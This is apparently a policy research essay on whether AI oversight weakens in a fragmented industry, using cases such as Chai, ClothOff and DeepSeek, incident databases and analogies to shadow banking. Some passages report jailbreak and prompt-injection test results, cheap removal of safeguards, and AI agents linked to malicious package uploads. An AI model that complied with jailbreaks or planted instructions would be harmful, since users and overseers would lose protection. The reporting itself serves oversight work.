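Chai's answer stands out because the company had promised in 2023 to show people with suicidal thoughts a message urging them to seek help. It may have dropped the feature, or the feature may never have worked as promised. Either way, nobody with the power to demand an answer seems to have checked for two and a half years. Companies can easily let promises made under pressure from news coverage lapse once reporters move on.

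This review allows a fairer comparison than most evidence, because all four companies answered the same questions about the same three months. It fits the idea that visibility improves conduct, but Character.AI also had more money and was already defending lawsuits. Four companies are too few to separate these explanations. eSafety also cautions that choosing these companies doesn't imply they were worse than others.

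Complaints can be a poor guide to conduct at small companies. During those three months, Character.AI confirmed 1,527 complaints about material involving child sexual abuse, about 190 times as many as the eight Chai confirmed. Yet only about five times as many Australian children had used Character.AI as had used Chai. The complaints came from around the world, so the two ratios aren't strictly comparable. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that Chai's users had less opportunity to complain, or that Chai confirmed fewer of their complaints.

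Every company responded in some way. By March 2026, according to eSafety, Character.AI had removed open-ended chat for under-18s, Chai had begun charging for access, and Nomi had promised better age checks. Chub AI withdrew from Australia instead. A regulator with legal powers that chooses to investigate obscure companies can evidently learn a lot about them in about five months.

Most other reviews provide little information about small firms. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined how AI vendors handle reports of security faults, but it focused on the most significant products and warns that its results may not apply to smaller vendors. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children but did not record which company provided the AI.

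### Who appears in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI. Contributors submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors group those about the same event into one incident. The database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha, Owen and colleagues examined it in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026).

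*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) grouped the incidents in a database by the organisation that deployed the AI system, and large companies appeared most often. Tesla and Facebook each accounted for 6% of incidents, Google for 4%, Amazon and OpenAI for 3% each, and the robotaxi company Cruise for 2%. These six made up about a quarter of the database. The rest involved everyone else using AI, including police forces and schools, so they can't all be counted as harms from small AI companies.

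Incident reports often don't identify the developer of the AI involved. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) found that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. In MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which covers a longer period, the share is almost half. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that when scams spread on Facebook, reports implicate Meta but don't identify the tool the scammers used. A famous company can therefore receive the attention for harm that an obscure company's product helped cause. However, some of the unidentified tools probably came from OpenAI or Google.

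A well-known developer's role in a harm can also go unnoticed. In May 2026, someone flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with malicious packages, and RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days. The AI Incident Database's *Software developers* reports that researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the platform, but not that they had uploaded the packages.

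The database depends heavily on the press. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) note that only a small fraction of the incidents reported in the media reach it, and that almost all of those come from English-language reports. They also warn against using the number of articles listed for an incident to measure public attention, because one prolific contributor stopped looking for more when the articles became repetitive or time ran out.

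Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and its appearance in such a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, make a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the incident must fit its definition. Small differences at each step compound. For example, if a harm from a famous company has an 80% chance of passing each step and a harm from an obscure one has a 60% chance, their chances of passing all six are 26% (0.8^6) and 5% (0.6^6). Even if both kinds of company caused the same number of harms, harms from famous companies would appear more than five times as often.

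The editors' own research also affects which incidents appear in the database. Reports about Kosovo's election prompted them to search older local coverage, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). About 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concerned Kosovo, a country of fewer than 2 million people. A similar search for incidents involving small AI companies might change the distribution just as much. The same batch included the failure of Google's earthquake alerts, more than three years after it happened, so an entry's date is a poor guide to when a harm first became public.

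A larger collection has similar gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined 9,001 incidents from three databases and compared them with the risks that companies had described to American investors. About three-quarters of the incidents involved no company registered with the US securities regulator. Many of those still involved famous companies. OpenAI alone accounted for more incidents than any registered company except Google's parent, Alphabet.

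Allmendinger and colleagues could check 1,901 incidents against company filings from before and after they happened. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of these. Eight companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla, had warned investors about the relevant kind of risk before 54% of their incidents, compared with 17% for the other 137 companies. This gap is weak evidence that prominent companies are more open, because the 137 include Amazon and Apple, which had warned of the relevant risk before only 20 of their 222 incidents. Part of the gap also arises because Allmendinger and colleagues grouped the companies by how many of their incidents had a matching disclosure.

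### The companies nobody caught

Obscure companies probably have more undiscovered practices than famous ones. Case histories omit these practices, and omitting them makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

The earlier worked example shows how large this distortion could be. We use its yearly chances of detection without help from rivals, and assume that every practice began five years ago and that researchers can study only those detected since then.

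| | Five firms | 100 firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly chance of detection | 64% | 5% |
| Share detected within five years | 99% | 23% |
| Average lag among detected cases | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |
| True average lag | 1.6 years | 20 years |

Practices in the fragmented industry would stay hidden about 13 times as long, and more than three-quarters of them would still be secret. Someone who looked only at the detected cases would conclude that they stayed hidden about twice as long. Most harms from obscure companies could therefore never be discovered, even though the lags at Chai and ClothOff were short. The short lags don't prove this, since nobody knows the real chance of detection.

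Some harms are also less likely to come to light, whoever causes them. A chatbot's shocking reply can spread across social media in a day. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single victim can afford to challenge the model, and the lender might replace it before anyone notices the pattern. Small vendors could be selling many such systems without any record of the harm they cause.

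### After exposure

Exposure made Clearview famous but did not shut it down. *Clearview AI and Facial Recognition* (Schneier, 2020) reports that within days of the *New York Times* article, Twitter told the company to stop copying photographs. European regulators later imposed several fines, including one of €30.5 million in the Netherlands in 2024, but Clearview has no office in Europe and disputes their authority. Police searches on the app doubled in 2023, according to a report by The Record that Mengesha and colleagues cite. The publicity may have helped Clearview by making more police forces aware of the app.

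A former ClothOff employee told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that the service's operators seemed unimpressed by San Francisco's lawsuit and had bought a network of similar services. The magazine found evidence that they owned at least ten. TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake porn* describes a teenager's attempt to sue ClothOff. By then, app stores and many social platforms had removed ClothOff, but people could still reach it through its website and the messaging service Telegram. The teenager's complaint names a company in the British Virgin Islands and two people in Minsk, according to Indicator. She may struggle to enforce a judgment against them even if she wins.

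Large technology companies are among the few that can hinder such operators. Meta sued the maker of CrushAI, another app that produces fake nudes, for repeatedly evading its checks on advertisements (SiliconANGLE (2025)). But these companies' checks are easy to fool. FindLaw describes developers who make an app behave differently near Apple's headquarters to get it past the company's reviewers. By the time Apple removes the app, both its maker and Apple have earned money from it.

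Governments can sometimes shut a service down. In September 2026 New York authorities seized 12 websites that distributed AI-generated pornography of about 1,200 people, according to the OECD. But GenNomis disappeared without any known official action. Its owners could open a similar site under another name, and outsiders might not recognise the connection.

Services like ClothOff are hard to stop partly because they need only a website, a way to take payments and a model that may be free to download. A frontier developer needs investors, large numbers of chips and skilled staff, so it couldn't easily disappear and reopen in another country. These cases are therefore a poor guide to how frontier developers would behave in a fragmented field, but a better one to what small operators might do once open-weight models give them abilities that only the leading developers had a few months earlier.

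## DeepSeek before and after January 2025

Unlike the companies that joined the S&P 500, DeepSeek was almost unknown outside its industry before January 2025, when it became famous worldwide in about a week. Its models barely changed during that week, so comparing the company before and after shows the effect of visibility better than comparing two different companies.

### A little-known developer with good models

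Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in July 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. By the end of 2024 the company had released a series of open-weight models, ending with V3 that December. It published V3's size and the amount of training data, and put the cost of the training run at about $5.6 million. Leading American developers were not publishing this sort of information. DeepSeek was already open about technical details before it became famous, so that openness can't have been a response to fame.

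Specialists had noticed DeepSeek before January 2025. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published a translated interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, on 27 November 2024 and called the company "The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race". Liang kept a fairly low profile, and ChinaTalk mentions only two exclusive interviews, both with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. DeepSeek had also taken no outside investment, so it had less reason to seek publicity.

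Western regulators and legislators seem to have taken no action against DeepSeek before January 2025. South Korea's privacy regulator had inspected six major AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but DeepSeek had not yet launched its app there.

### Eight months of official attention

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025. Machine-learning specialists reacted immediately, but the wider public took another week to react, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store. Nvidia lost roughly $590 billion in market value that day, as investors worried that good AI might need fewer of the company's chips.

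Italy's privacy authority wrote to DeepSeek the next day. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order that followed, records DeepSeek's reply that it had not entered the Italian market, that European privacy law did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from Italian stores. The authority found that the law did apply and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The order came two days after the authority's first questions. People in Italy could still reach the service through its website.

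The security company Wiz examined DeepSeek because of the publicity. Within minutes, its researchers found a database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret access keys. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it on 29 January.

Governments also restricted their own staff's use of DeepSeek. The US Navy told its members on 28 January not to use it, and Australia and Texas soon banned it from government devices. A later American defence law required the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to remove it from their own and their contractors' devices.

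South Korea's regulator persuaded DeepSeek to suspend its app there in mid-February. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek had admitted to giving too little thought to the country's privacy laws. Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* (2025) reports that the regulator expected to finish faster than the five months or so it had spent inspecting the six earlier services, because it now had more experience and only one company to examine. It had published its findings by 24 April. So some of the work of examining AI companies doesn't have to be repeated for each one.

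The US House Select Committee on China (2025) published a report on 16 April that called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security". It accused the company of sending Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company, slanting answers to suit the Communist Party, and using restricted Nvidia chips, and said it had probably copied American models. The last two allegations concern how DeepSeek built its models, so that conduct would have taken place before the company became famous.

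The US government published its technical evaluation on 30 September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When evaluators used a common jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. The Commerce Secretary used the results to announce that "American AI dominates", so the department had a political interest in finding a gap. But the jailbreak gap is probably too large for favourable framing to explain.

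### Faults that came before the fame

The table shows when each practice is known to have begun, and what DeepSeek did about it.

| Practice | Earliest known date | Public finding | DeepSeek's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete privacy policy | December 2024 | Italy, 30 January 2025 | New version on 28 March |
| Database without a password | Logs from 6 January 2025 | Wiz, 29 January | Closed promptly |
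| Korean users' prompts sent to a ByteDance affiliate | 15 January 2025 | South Korea, 24 April | Stopped on 10 April |
| No way to keep prompts out of training | 15 January 2025 | South Korea, 24 April | Opt-out added on 17 March |
| No age check | 15 January 2025 | South Korea, 24 April | Added by 24 April |
| Models easy to jailbreak | R1, 20 January 2025 | NIST, 30 September | No clear improvement by August |

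Italy's order dates the privacy policy to 5 December 2025, which must be a slip for 2024. The database may not have been open for the whole period its logs cover, so 23 days is only a rough estimate of how long the exposure went undetected.

These lags are short, but most of the practices were also new. DeepSeek launched its app in South Korea on 15 January, so nobody could have objected to its handling of Korean users' data in 2024. It is fairer to compare DeepSeek with the obscure companies by how long officials took to respond once there was conduct to investigate. Italy questioned DeepSeek eight days after R1's release, while Chai went more than two years without a known compulsory demand.

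Some of the concerns arose because DeepSeek gained new users. An Italian regulator has little reason to care that an app stores data in China until Italians use it, and a navy has no need to ban a product its sailors don't use. But the weak safeguards and slanted answers were properties of the models, and anyone could have downloaded V3 in December 2024 and tested for them.

The best-known figure from the Korean investigation probably overstates the number of people affected. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that DeepSeek may have improperly sent about 1.5 million users' information abroad, and that the app had around 50,000 daily users for a month. Since 50,000 times 30 is 1.5 million, the regulator seems to have counted anyone who used the app every day as 30 users.

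### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek's data handling improved most where a regulator had asked detailed questions. DeepSeek had sent Korean prompts to Volcano, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, and argued that it needed Volcano's services for security and to improve the app. The regulator replied that this did not require sending whole prompts. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that DeepSeek also deleted a privacy policy clause about recording users' typing rhythms. The company said it had written the clause while still designing the service and had never collected such data, in which case the deletion changed only its disclosure.

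Downloads resumed in South Korea on 28 April with a privacy policy in Korean. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek only partly accepted the regulator's recommendations. In Italy, DeepSeek had withdrawn the app from stores and disputed the regulator's jurisdiction instead of offering a list of fixes as it did in South Korea, though both regulators were examining much the same product. DeepSeek may have wanted Korean users more, or it may have had more reason to cooperate because the Korean regulator suspended the app while working through the problems.

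The models' safeguards are less encouraging. NIST tested R1 from January, an updated R1 from May and V3.1 from August, and found the May version the most secure. So seven months after becoming famous, DeepSeek released a model less secure than its predecessor. Improving safeguards is harder than adding an opt-out button, and no regulator had required DeepSeek to do it.

DeepSeek also began publishing more of its code in late February 2025, but it had favoured openness before it became famous. Its first score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in December 2025, was still below average.

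People kept using DeepSeek's models despite official warnings. According to NIST, downloads from model-sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. As with Clearview, the publicity that brought scrutiny probably also brought customers. By late 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was among the most-used models on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. The company had raised $7 billion that May and was reportedly preparing to list its shares, which would require it to disclose much more about its finances.

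### Other Chinese developers in the same months

DeepSeek had close competitors. Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as DeepSeek's R1 and also claimed to match OpenAI's best reasoning model. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max nine days later and claimed that it beat V3. Neither release led to anything like the investigations and bans that DeepSeek faced over the next month. The comparison is imperfect because Moonshot had few users outside China and had not made k1.5 available to download.

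A less visible developer could still attract official action. In mid-January 2025, days before DeepSeek released R1, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on its Entity List, which restricts American companies from selling it technology. Few Americans would have heard of Zhipu, but the department was worried about its help to the Chinese military, and officials who monitor such links can notice a company before it becomes popular.

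The gap in technical scrutiny narrowed later in the year. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers a model that Moonshot released on 6 November 2025 and the evaluators tested that same month. They had taken more than eight months to publish results for R1. In between, President Trump had directed them in his AI Action Plan to evaluate leading Chinese models, probably in part because of DeepSeek's success. They could then apply much the same methods to Moonshot, which most of the public still didn't know.

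CAISI also evaluated DeepSeek's V4 soon after its release in April 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. Official testing of DeepSeek's models thus continued even after the company's share of news coverage of AI companies had become very small.

### The House report of November 2026

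In April 2026 two House committees began asking how American companies used Chinese open-weight models. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees' Republican chairs published the results on 20 November.

According to the report, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, including one for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Most of those people had probably never heard of Qwen. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer, so even full access to Alibaba's customer records might not have revealed that Airbnb was using Qwen.

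The committees therefore learned about a less visible developer by questioning its well-known American users. This works only if investigators can guess who the users are. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) found that much of the use was hard to track, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. One of the report's 12 recommendations is an "AI bill of materials" that would identify the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). That would help investigators whether or not a model's developer was well known.

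The report presents Zhipu as at least as serious a concern as DeepSeek. In September 2026 an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, a model judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. The report estimates that someone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

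It also describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korea had investigated DeepSeek more thoroughly than almost any other country, but its privacy regulator had asked about consent forms and data transfers, and the answers could not have prevented someone from using a downloaded model to attack a bank.

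The report's political purpose is to encourage the United States to build competing open models, and Congress was already considering a bill to promote such models in September. Its evidence about Airbnb and the others is still useful because it came from the companies themselves.

### Fame, success and Chinese ownership

Nvidia's shares fell a week after R1's release. The model was as capable on 21 January as on 28 January, but regulators and the Navy acted only after the app and the share price had made the news, so its capability alone was not enough to prompt them.

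Chinese ownership can't explain the timing either, because DeepSeek was already Chinese-owned in 2024. It does help explain the form of the response. Governments would probably not have banned a Canadian chatbot from their devices so quickly, and the House committee exists to investigate China. Privacy regulators, however, have also acted against American products. Italy's blocked the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023 and ChatGPT the following month. Replika was much less famous than DeepSeek, so a determined regulator doesn't always wait until a product is famous to act.

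Visibility is much harder to separate from success. The Italian authority, Garante privacy, pointed out in its announcement *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) that millions of people had downloaded the app within days. An app with millions of new users can do more harm than one with a few thousand, so a good regulator would give it more attention even without press coverage. The market shock came in the same week and gave politicians another reason to care. A single case can't show how much each of these factors mattered, and DeepSeek is worth studying only because it became famous.

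The DeepSeek case offers some evidence on whether watchdogs have a fixed amount of attention to give. If they did, scrutiny of DeepSeek should have reduced scrutiny of other developers. The record from 2025 shows little sign of this. Senators and the FTC also sent OpenAI more questions than before, and the American evaluators who tested DeepSeek went on to test Moonshot. Total scrutiny probably grew, although nobody can count the stories that reporters dropped to write about DeepSeek. But that growth was caused by an app reaching the top of the app store and a $590 billion fall in one company's value, and very few developers in a field of fifty similar ones could expect to cause anything like that.

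## Banking: lending that moved outside regulated banks

DeepSeek came under scrutiny as it gained users, but in banking, business has often moved from closely supervised companies to less supervised ones. Economists have measured this shift in detail, partly because American regulators keep a register of who owns each large shared loan.

Shadow banks are institutions that supply credit but aren't supervised as banks. They include hedge funds, finance companies and many mortgage lenders. They can't take government-insured deposits, and they usually can't borrow from the central bank in an emergency.

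Both limits worried supervisors after the 2008 financial crisis. Insured depositors have little reason to rush to withdraw their money, but a shadow bank's creditors may all demand repayment at once. The shadow bank then has to stop lending or sell its loans quickly, which lowers the price of similar loans held by others. Governments responded to the crisis by making banks fund more of their lending with capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. If this made bank loans more expensive, borrowers might go to shadow banks instead, taking some of the risk out of the banks that supervisors had just made safer.

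### Who took over the lending

Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru (2018) studied American mortgages in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*. Shadow banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. To find out why, they compared places where banks faced more or less regulatory pressure, including higher capital requirements and lawsuits over earlier mortgages. Banks retreated further where the pressure was greater, and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

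In their model, regulation accounts for roughly 60% of the shadow banks' growth and technology, such as online applications, for 30%. The local comparisons are good evidence that regulation moved some lending, but the 60% depends on the model's assumptions. The business moved to lenders with lighter rules, including well-known ones such as Quicken Loans, a shadow bank that advertised on national television.

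In *The Rise of Shadow Banking*, Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021) examined large corporate loans shared by several lenders. They used the regulators' register for 1993 to 2014 to track who owned each share after the loan began. They then compared banks that held shares of the same loan in the same year, so differences between borrowers could not explain the results. Banks with less capital were more likely to sell their shares, and shadow banks bought many of them. When the capital of a loan's banks was one standard deviation lower, shadow banks' share of the loan was 3.25 percentage points higher, at about 26% compared with an average of 23%.

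A bank short of capital might also be badly run, and bad management could be the real reason it sells loans. Irani and colleagues therefore used unexpected details in the US version of Basel III, an international agreement on bank capital. Those details left some banks short of capital for reasons unrelated to their corporate lending, and those banks sold loans too.

These two studies mostly measure the cost of rules, and a capital requirement can be expensive even for a bank that is never inspected. A third study comes closer to measuring scrutiny. In March 2013, three American regulators issued guidance on leveraged lending, meaning loans to companies that already have a lot of debt or look risky for other reasons. The guidance set out what supervisors expected of every bank they oversaw. Kim, Plosser and Santos, economists at the New York Fed, studied what happened next and published their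 full results in 2018.

Liberty Street Economics' *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?* (2016) reports early findings. It counts a loan as leveraged if the interest rate was at least 2.5 percentage points above a standard benchmark. Leveraged loans fell as a share of corporate lending after the guidance, so weaker overall loan demand can't explain the decline. The largest banks, which a special committee supervises because their failure could threaten the financial system, cut back most. Non-banks increased their leveraged lending over the same period.

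All the banks had received the same guidance, so the larger response at the most closely watched ones suggests that supervision changed their conduct. But in the 2018 version, Kim and colleagues found that the large banks responded mainly after November 2014, when the regulators clarified what they wanted. Non-banks also borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new lending. A large bank could therefore stop lending to a risky company and still lend to the non-bank that lent to the company instead.

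Two of the three regulators withdrew the guidance in December 2025. The OCC (2025), which supervises national banks, blamed it for "pushing this type of lending outside of the regulatory perimeter". The OCC also considered the guidance too restrictive, so displacement was not its only objection. Still, it used displacement to argue for relaxing scrutiny of the banks, when displacement could equally have supported extending scrutiny to the funds.

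### Banks that stop just short of a threshold

Some banks stay small to avoid stricter rules. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added requirements for banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and further requirements for those with more than $50 billion. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, found an unusual number of banks just below these thresholds and used it to estimate what the rules cost. The estimate assumes that a bank will give up profitable growth only if crossing the threshold would cost it more.

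Alvero and colleagues estimate that regulation costs a bank with just over $50 billion in assets about $4.2 million a year, or 0.52% of profits. Only about a fifth of that comes from crossing the $50 billion threshold. The estimate is much lower than the costs that banks report. Banks may overstate their costs because they want fewer rules.

A later change in the thresholds provides a check. From 2020, regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with new ones at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) compares bank sizes before and after. Under the old rules, around three-quarters of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. That clustering eased after the change, and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often. A new cluster formed just below $100 billion, and a weaker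 one below $250 billion.

Some banks still grew past the new thresholds. Five crossed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before, but these numbers are too small to show much. Thresholds seem to delay some companies' growth without stopping it. A size threshold can also miss risk. The Kansas City Fed notes that smaller banks may be more likely to fail.

A bank can stay below a threshold by selling a few loans. The closest equivalent for an AI developer would be stopping a training run slightly early.

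### What supervisors could not see

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, measures the non-bank sector every year. Its *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) puts the sector's assets at $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51% of the world's financial assets. The sector grew by 9.4% that year, twice as fast as banks.

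These figures overstate the size of shadow banking because they include pension funds, insurers and funds that own shares. Much of the growth came from rising share prices rather than loans leaving banks. The FSB's narrower measure, which covers activities with risks similar to a bank's, comes to $76.3 trillion, or 15.4% of financial assets.

Supervisors know much less about private credit, in which a non-bank lender usually negotiates a loan directly with a company. When the FSB asked its members how much private credit they could identify, the total was about $0.5 trillion, a quarter to a third of commercial estimates of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Part of the gap arose because some countries supplied no figures. But regulators also had no standard definition of private credit, and often couldn't tell whether a fund had made a loan itself or bought it from a bank.

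Several failures then showed that lenders also lacked information. First Brands, an American maker of car parts, and Tricolor, which sold used cars and lent customers the money to buy them, collapsed in late 2025. Wealth Professional's *Private credit's retail boom is making regulators nervous* reports that they had hidden debts, and that creditors in 11 jurisdictions lacked adequate information until the bankruptcies. According to The Asian Banker's *FSB flags supervisory data gaps across $2t private credit market*, banks had lent to the two companies directly, to funds exposed to them, and to investors exposed to the resulting losses.

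Market Financial Solutions, a British mortgage lender, collapsed too. Reuters reported in May 2026 that HSBC had lost $400 million in connection with it. HSBC is one of the most closely supervised banks in the world, so lending that had escaped supervision cannot be the only cause of these surprises. Supervisors can examine a bank thoroughly and still miss a fraud or a hidden debt at one of its customers.

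Banks may not know their total exposure to private credit. FSB members counted about $220 billion of credit lines from banks to private-credit funds, which is under 0.5% of the banks' assets. Wealth Professional reports that, judging by commercial data, the real total may be over double that amount. American Banker's *Private credit opacity poses risk to financial system* reports that some banks struggle to add up their lending through complicated arrangements. The rules may also encourage this indirect lending. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, complained in May that banks get better treatment for lending to a private-credit fund than for lending directly to a creditworthy company, according to The DESK's *The Fed and BofE call out private credit’s gathering storm*.

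Supervisors have since tried to learn about the funds through the banks. *Private-credit worries spur Fed review* (Dimauro, 2026) reported in October that New York Fed officials had been visiting large banks to review their loans to private-credit firms. The House committees similarly learned about Chinese AI models by questioning Airbnb. A few large, well-supervised companies can therefore help officials learn about a fragmented market, as long as the large companies do business with the small ones and keep good records of it.

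Even so, progress has been slow. A House of Lords committee warned in January that there was too little data on private markets, and the Bank of England later refused to speed up its first stress test of private credit, according to City AM's *Bank of England rebuffs calls to speed up ‘shadow banking’ stress test*.

### Whether the risk moved somewhere safer

Moving a risky loan out of a bank can make the financial system safer. Suppose a bank lends $100, of which $90 comes from depositors and $10 from shareholders. A loss of $10 wipes out the shareholders and gives any uninsured depositors good reason to withdraw their money. Now suppose a private-credit fund lends $100 from investors who have agreed to leave their money in the fund for ten years. The investors bear the same loss, but they can't force the fund to sell its other loans by demanding their money back.

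Many private-credit funds resemble the second case. The FSB leaves most of them out of its narrow measure because they have little debt of their own, don't depend on short-term borrowing and aren't generally prone to runs. Kim and colleagues found no evidence that the non-banks that took over leveraged lending had laxer standards than the banks. On that evidence, the 2013 guidance reduced a risk at the banks whose failure would do the most damage, and at least some of the lending went to institutions better able to bear losses.

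The result depends on which non-banks take over. Irani and colleagues found that, among loans that existed just before the 2008 crisis, those with more shadow-bank funding were less likely to be renewed. Their prices also fell further. A shadow-bank share one standard deviation higher was associated with an extra fall equal to about 19% of the average fall. The effects were worst when the lenders had fragile funding themselves, such as hedge funds and broker-dealers. Irani and colleagues do not conclude that shadow banks made the economy worse off overall, because they did not measure the benefits of the extra credit.

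Private credit may also be growing more fragile as it attracts ordinary savers, who expect to withdraw their money sooner than a pension fund would. Reuters reported that major asset managers had limited withdrawals. The FSB warned in May 2026 that the market had not yet been through a prolonged downturn. So far the damage seems to have been modest. The Bank of England judged in its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) that the two American failures had a limited effect. Volkova (2026) reported in *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit* that Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook saw no added risk to the financial system for now, although she wanted more information.

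### Which AI work could move

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI to banking to argue that the law should regulate whole companies. The comparison doesn't show whether AI work would move to other companies under such regulation, which depends on what the work requires and how much the scrutiny costs.

Many institutions can raise money to lend, but there are limits to how much lending can move outside banks. In a later study of mortgages, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found that shadow banks readily replace banks in making loans that are easy to sell. Shadow banks are much less able to do so when the lender has to keep the loan and fund it for years, because they lack the deposits that banks use for this.

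Chips and specialist staff probably limit frontier training in the same way. If a law made frontier training unattractive for OpenAI, an unknown start-up could not simply take over the work. Another rich company or a developer in another country might, but either would probably be large enough for officials to notice.

Work that starts from an existing model is much easier to move, because fine-tuning an open-weight model takes far fewer chips than training one from scratch. The House committees estimated, for example, that a few thousand dollars of computing could remove one Chinese model's safeguards. A customer whom a leading developer refuses to serve could therefore turn to a small fine-tuner, as risky borrowers turned to non-banks. The work would also be harder to trace than a loan, because a bank that lends to a fund has a contract with it, while a developer may never know who downloaded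 its model.

Today's AI laws probably give companies little reason to move their work away from regulated developers. Capital rules make each additional loan more expensive, but publishing a safety framework costs about the same however many customers a developer has. A law that delayed releases for months, or made developers refuse profitable customers, would create much more pressure to move. The work most likely to move would be whatever a downloaded model could already do, and regulators who watched only the frontier developers would miss it.

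The banking studies compare institutions under different rules, and lending moved because the rules differed. They therefore don't show whether a fragmented AI frontier would get less scrutiny than a concentrated one. If fifty frontier developers all had the same duties and the same chance of an inspection, none would gain by taking over another's risky work. The evidence is more useful as a warning about laws that apply only to the largest companies, especially where smaller ones can do the same work.

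## Social media: large platforms and fringe sites

Online platforms are another industry where the strictest rules apply only to the largest companies. The European Union and the United Kingdom both measure size mainly by the number of users. By late 2026, regulators in both places had issued enough fines to give some idea of which companies they can enforce their rules against.

### Rules that depend on the number of users

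The EU's Digital Services Act gives every online platform some basic duties, such as letting people report illegal content. A service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must also assess and reduce the risks it creates for society, submit to a yearly audit and give researchers access to data. According to EU Monitor's *Questions and Answers*, the European Commission supervises these very large services itself and leaves the others to the member state where each is established. The first group, named in April 2023, consisted of 17 platforms and two search engines (Lacourt, 2023, *DSA*).

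Platforms count their own users and must update the figures at least every six months. The European Commission gives a newly designated service four months to comply, and removes the designation if the service stays below 45 million users for a year. How well known a service is doesn't affect its designation. WhatsApp was one of the world's best-known apps for years, but the law doesn't count private messaging. The Commission designated its channels feature, which broadcasts to followers, after finding that it averaged 51.7 million EU users in the first half of 2025, according to PYMNTS.

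A break-up could free companies from the strictest rules, as with the revenue test in the American AI laws. If a platform with 80 million users became two rivals with 40 million each, the Commission would stop supervising both after a year.

The UK's Online Safety Act also places duties on every service it covers, mainly to assess and deal with illegal content, and extra duties on three categories of service. Category 1 services have the most duties. This category includes services that recommend content and have more than 34 million UK users, or more than 7 million if users can also forward or share posts. Open Rights Group's *Free expression online* gives the lower figure as 10% of the population. Of the other two categories, one covers large search engines and the other covers services with direct messages and more than 3 million users.

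### The dispute over small, dangerous sites

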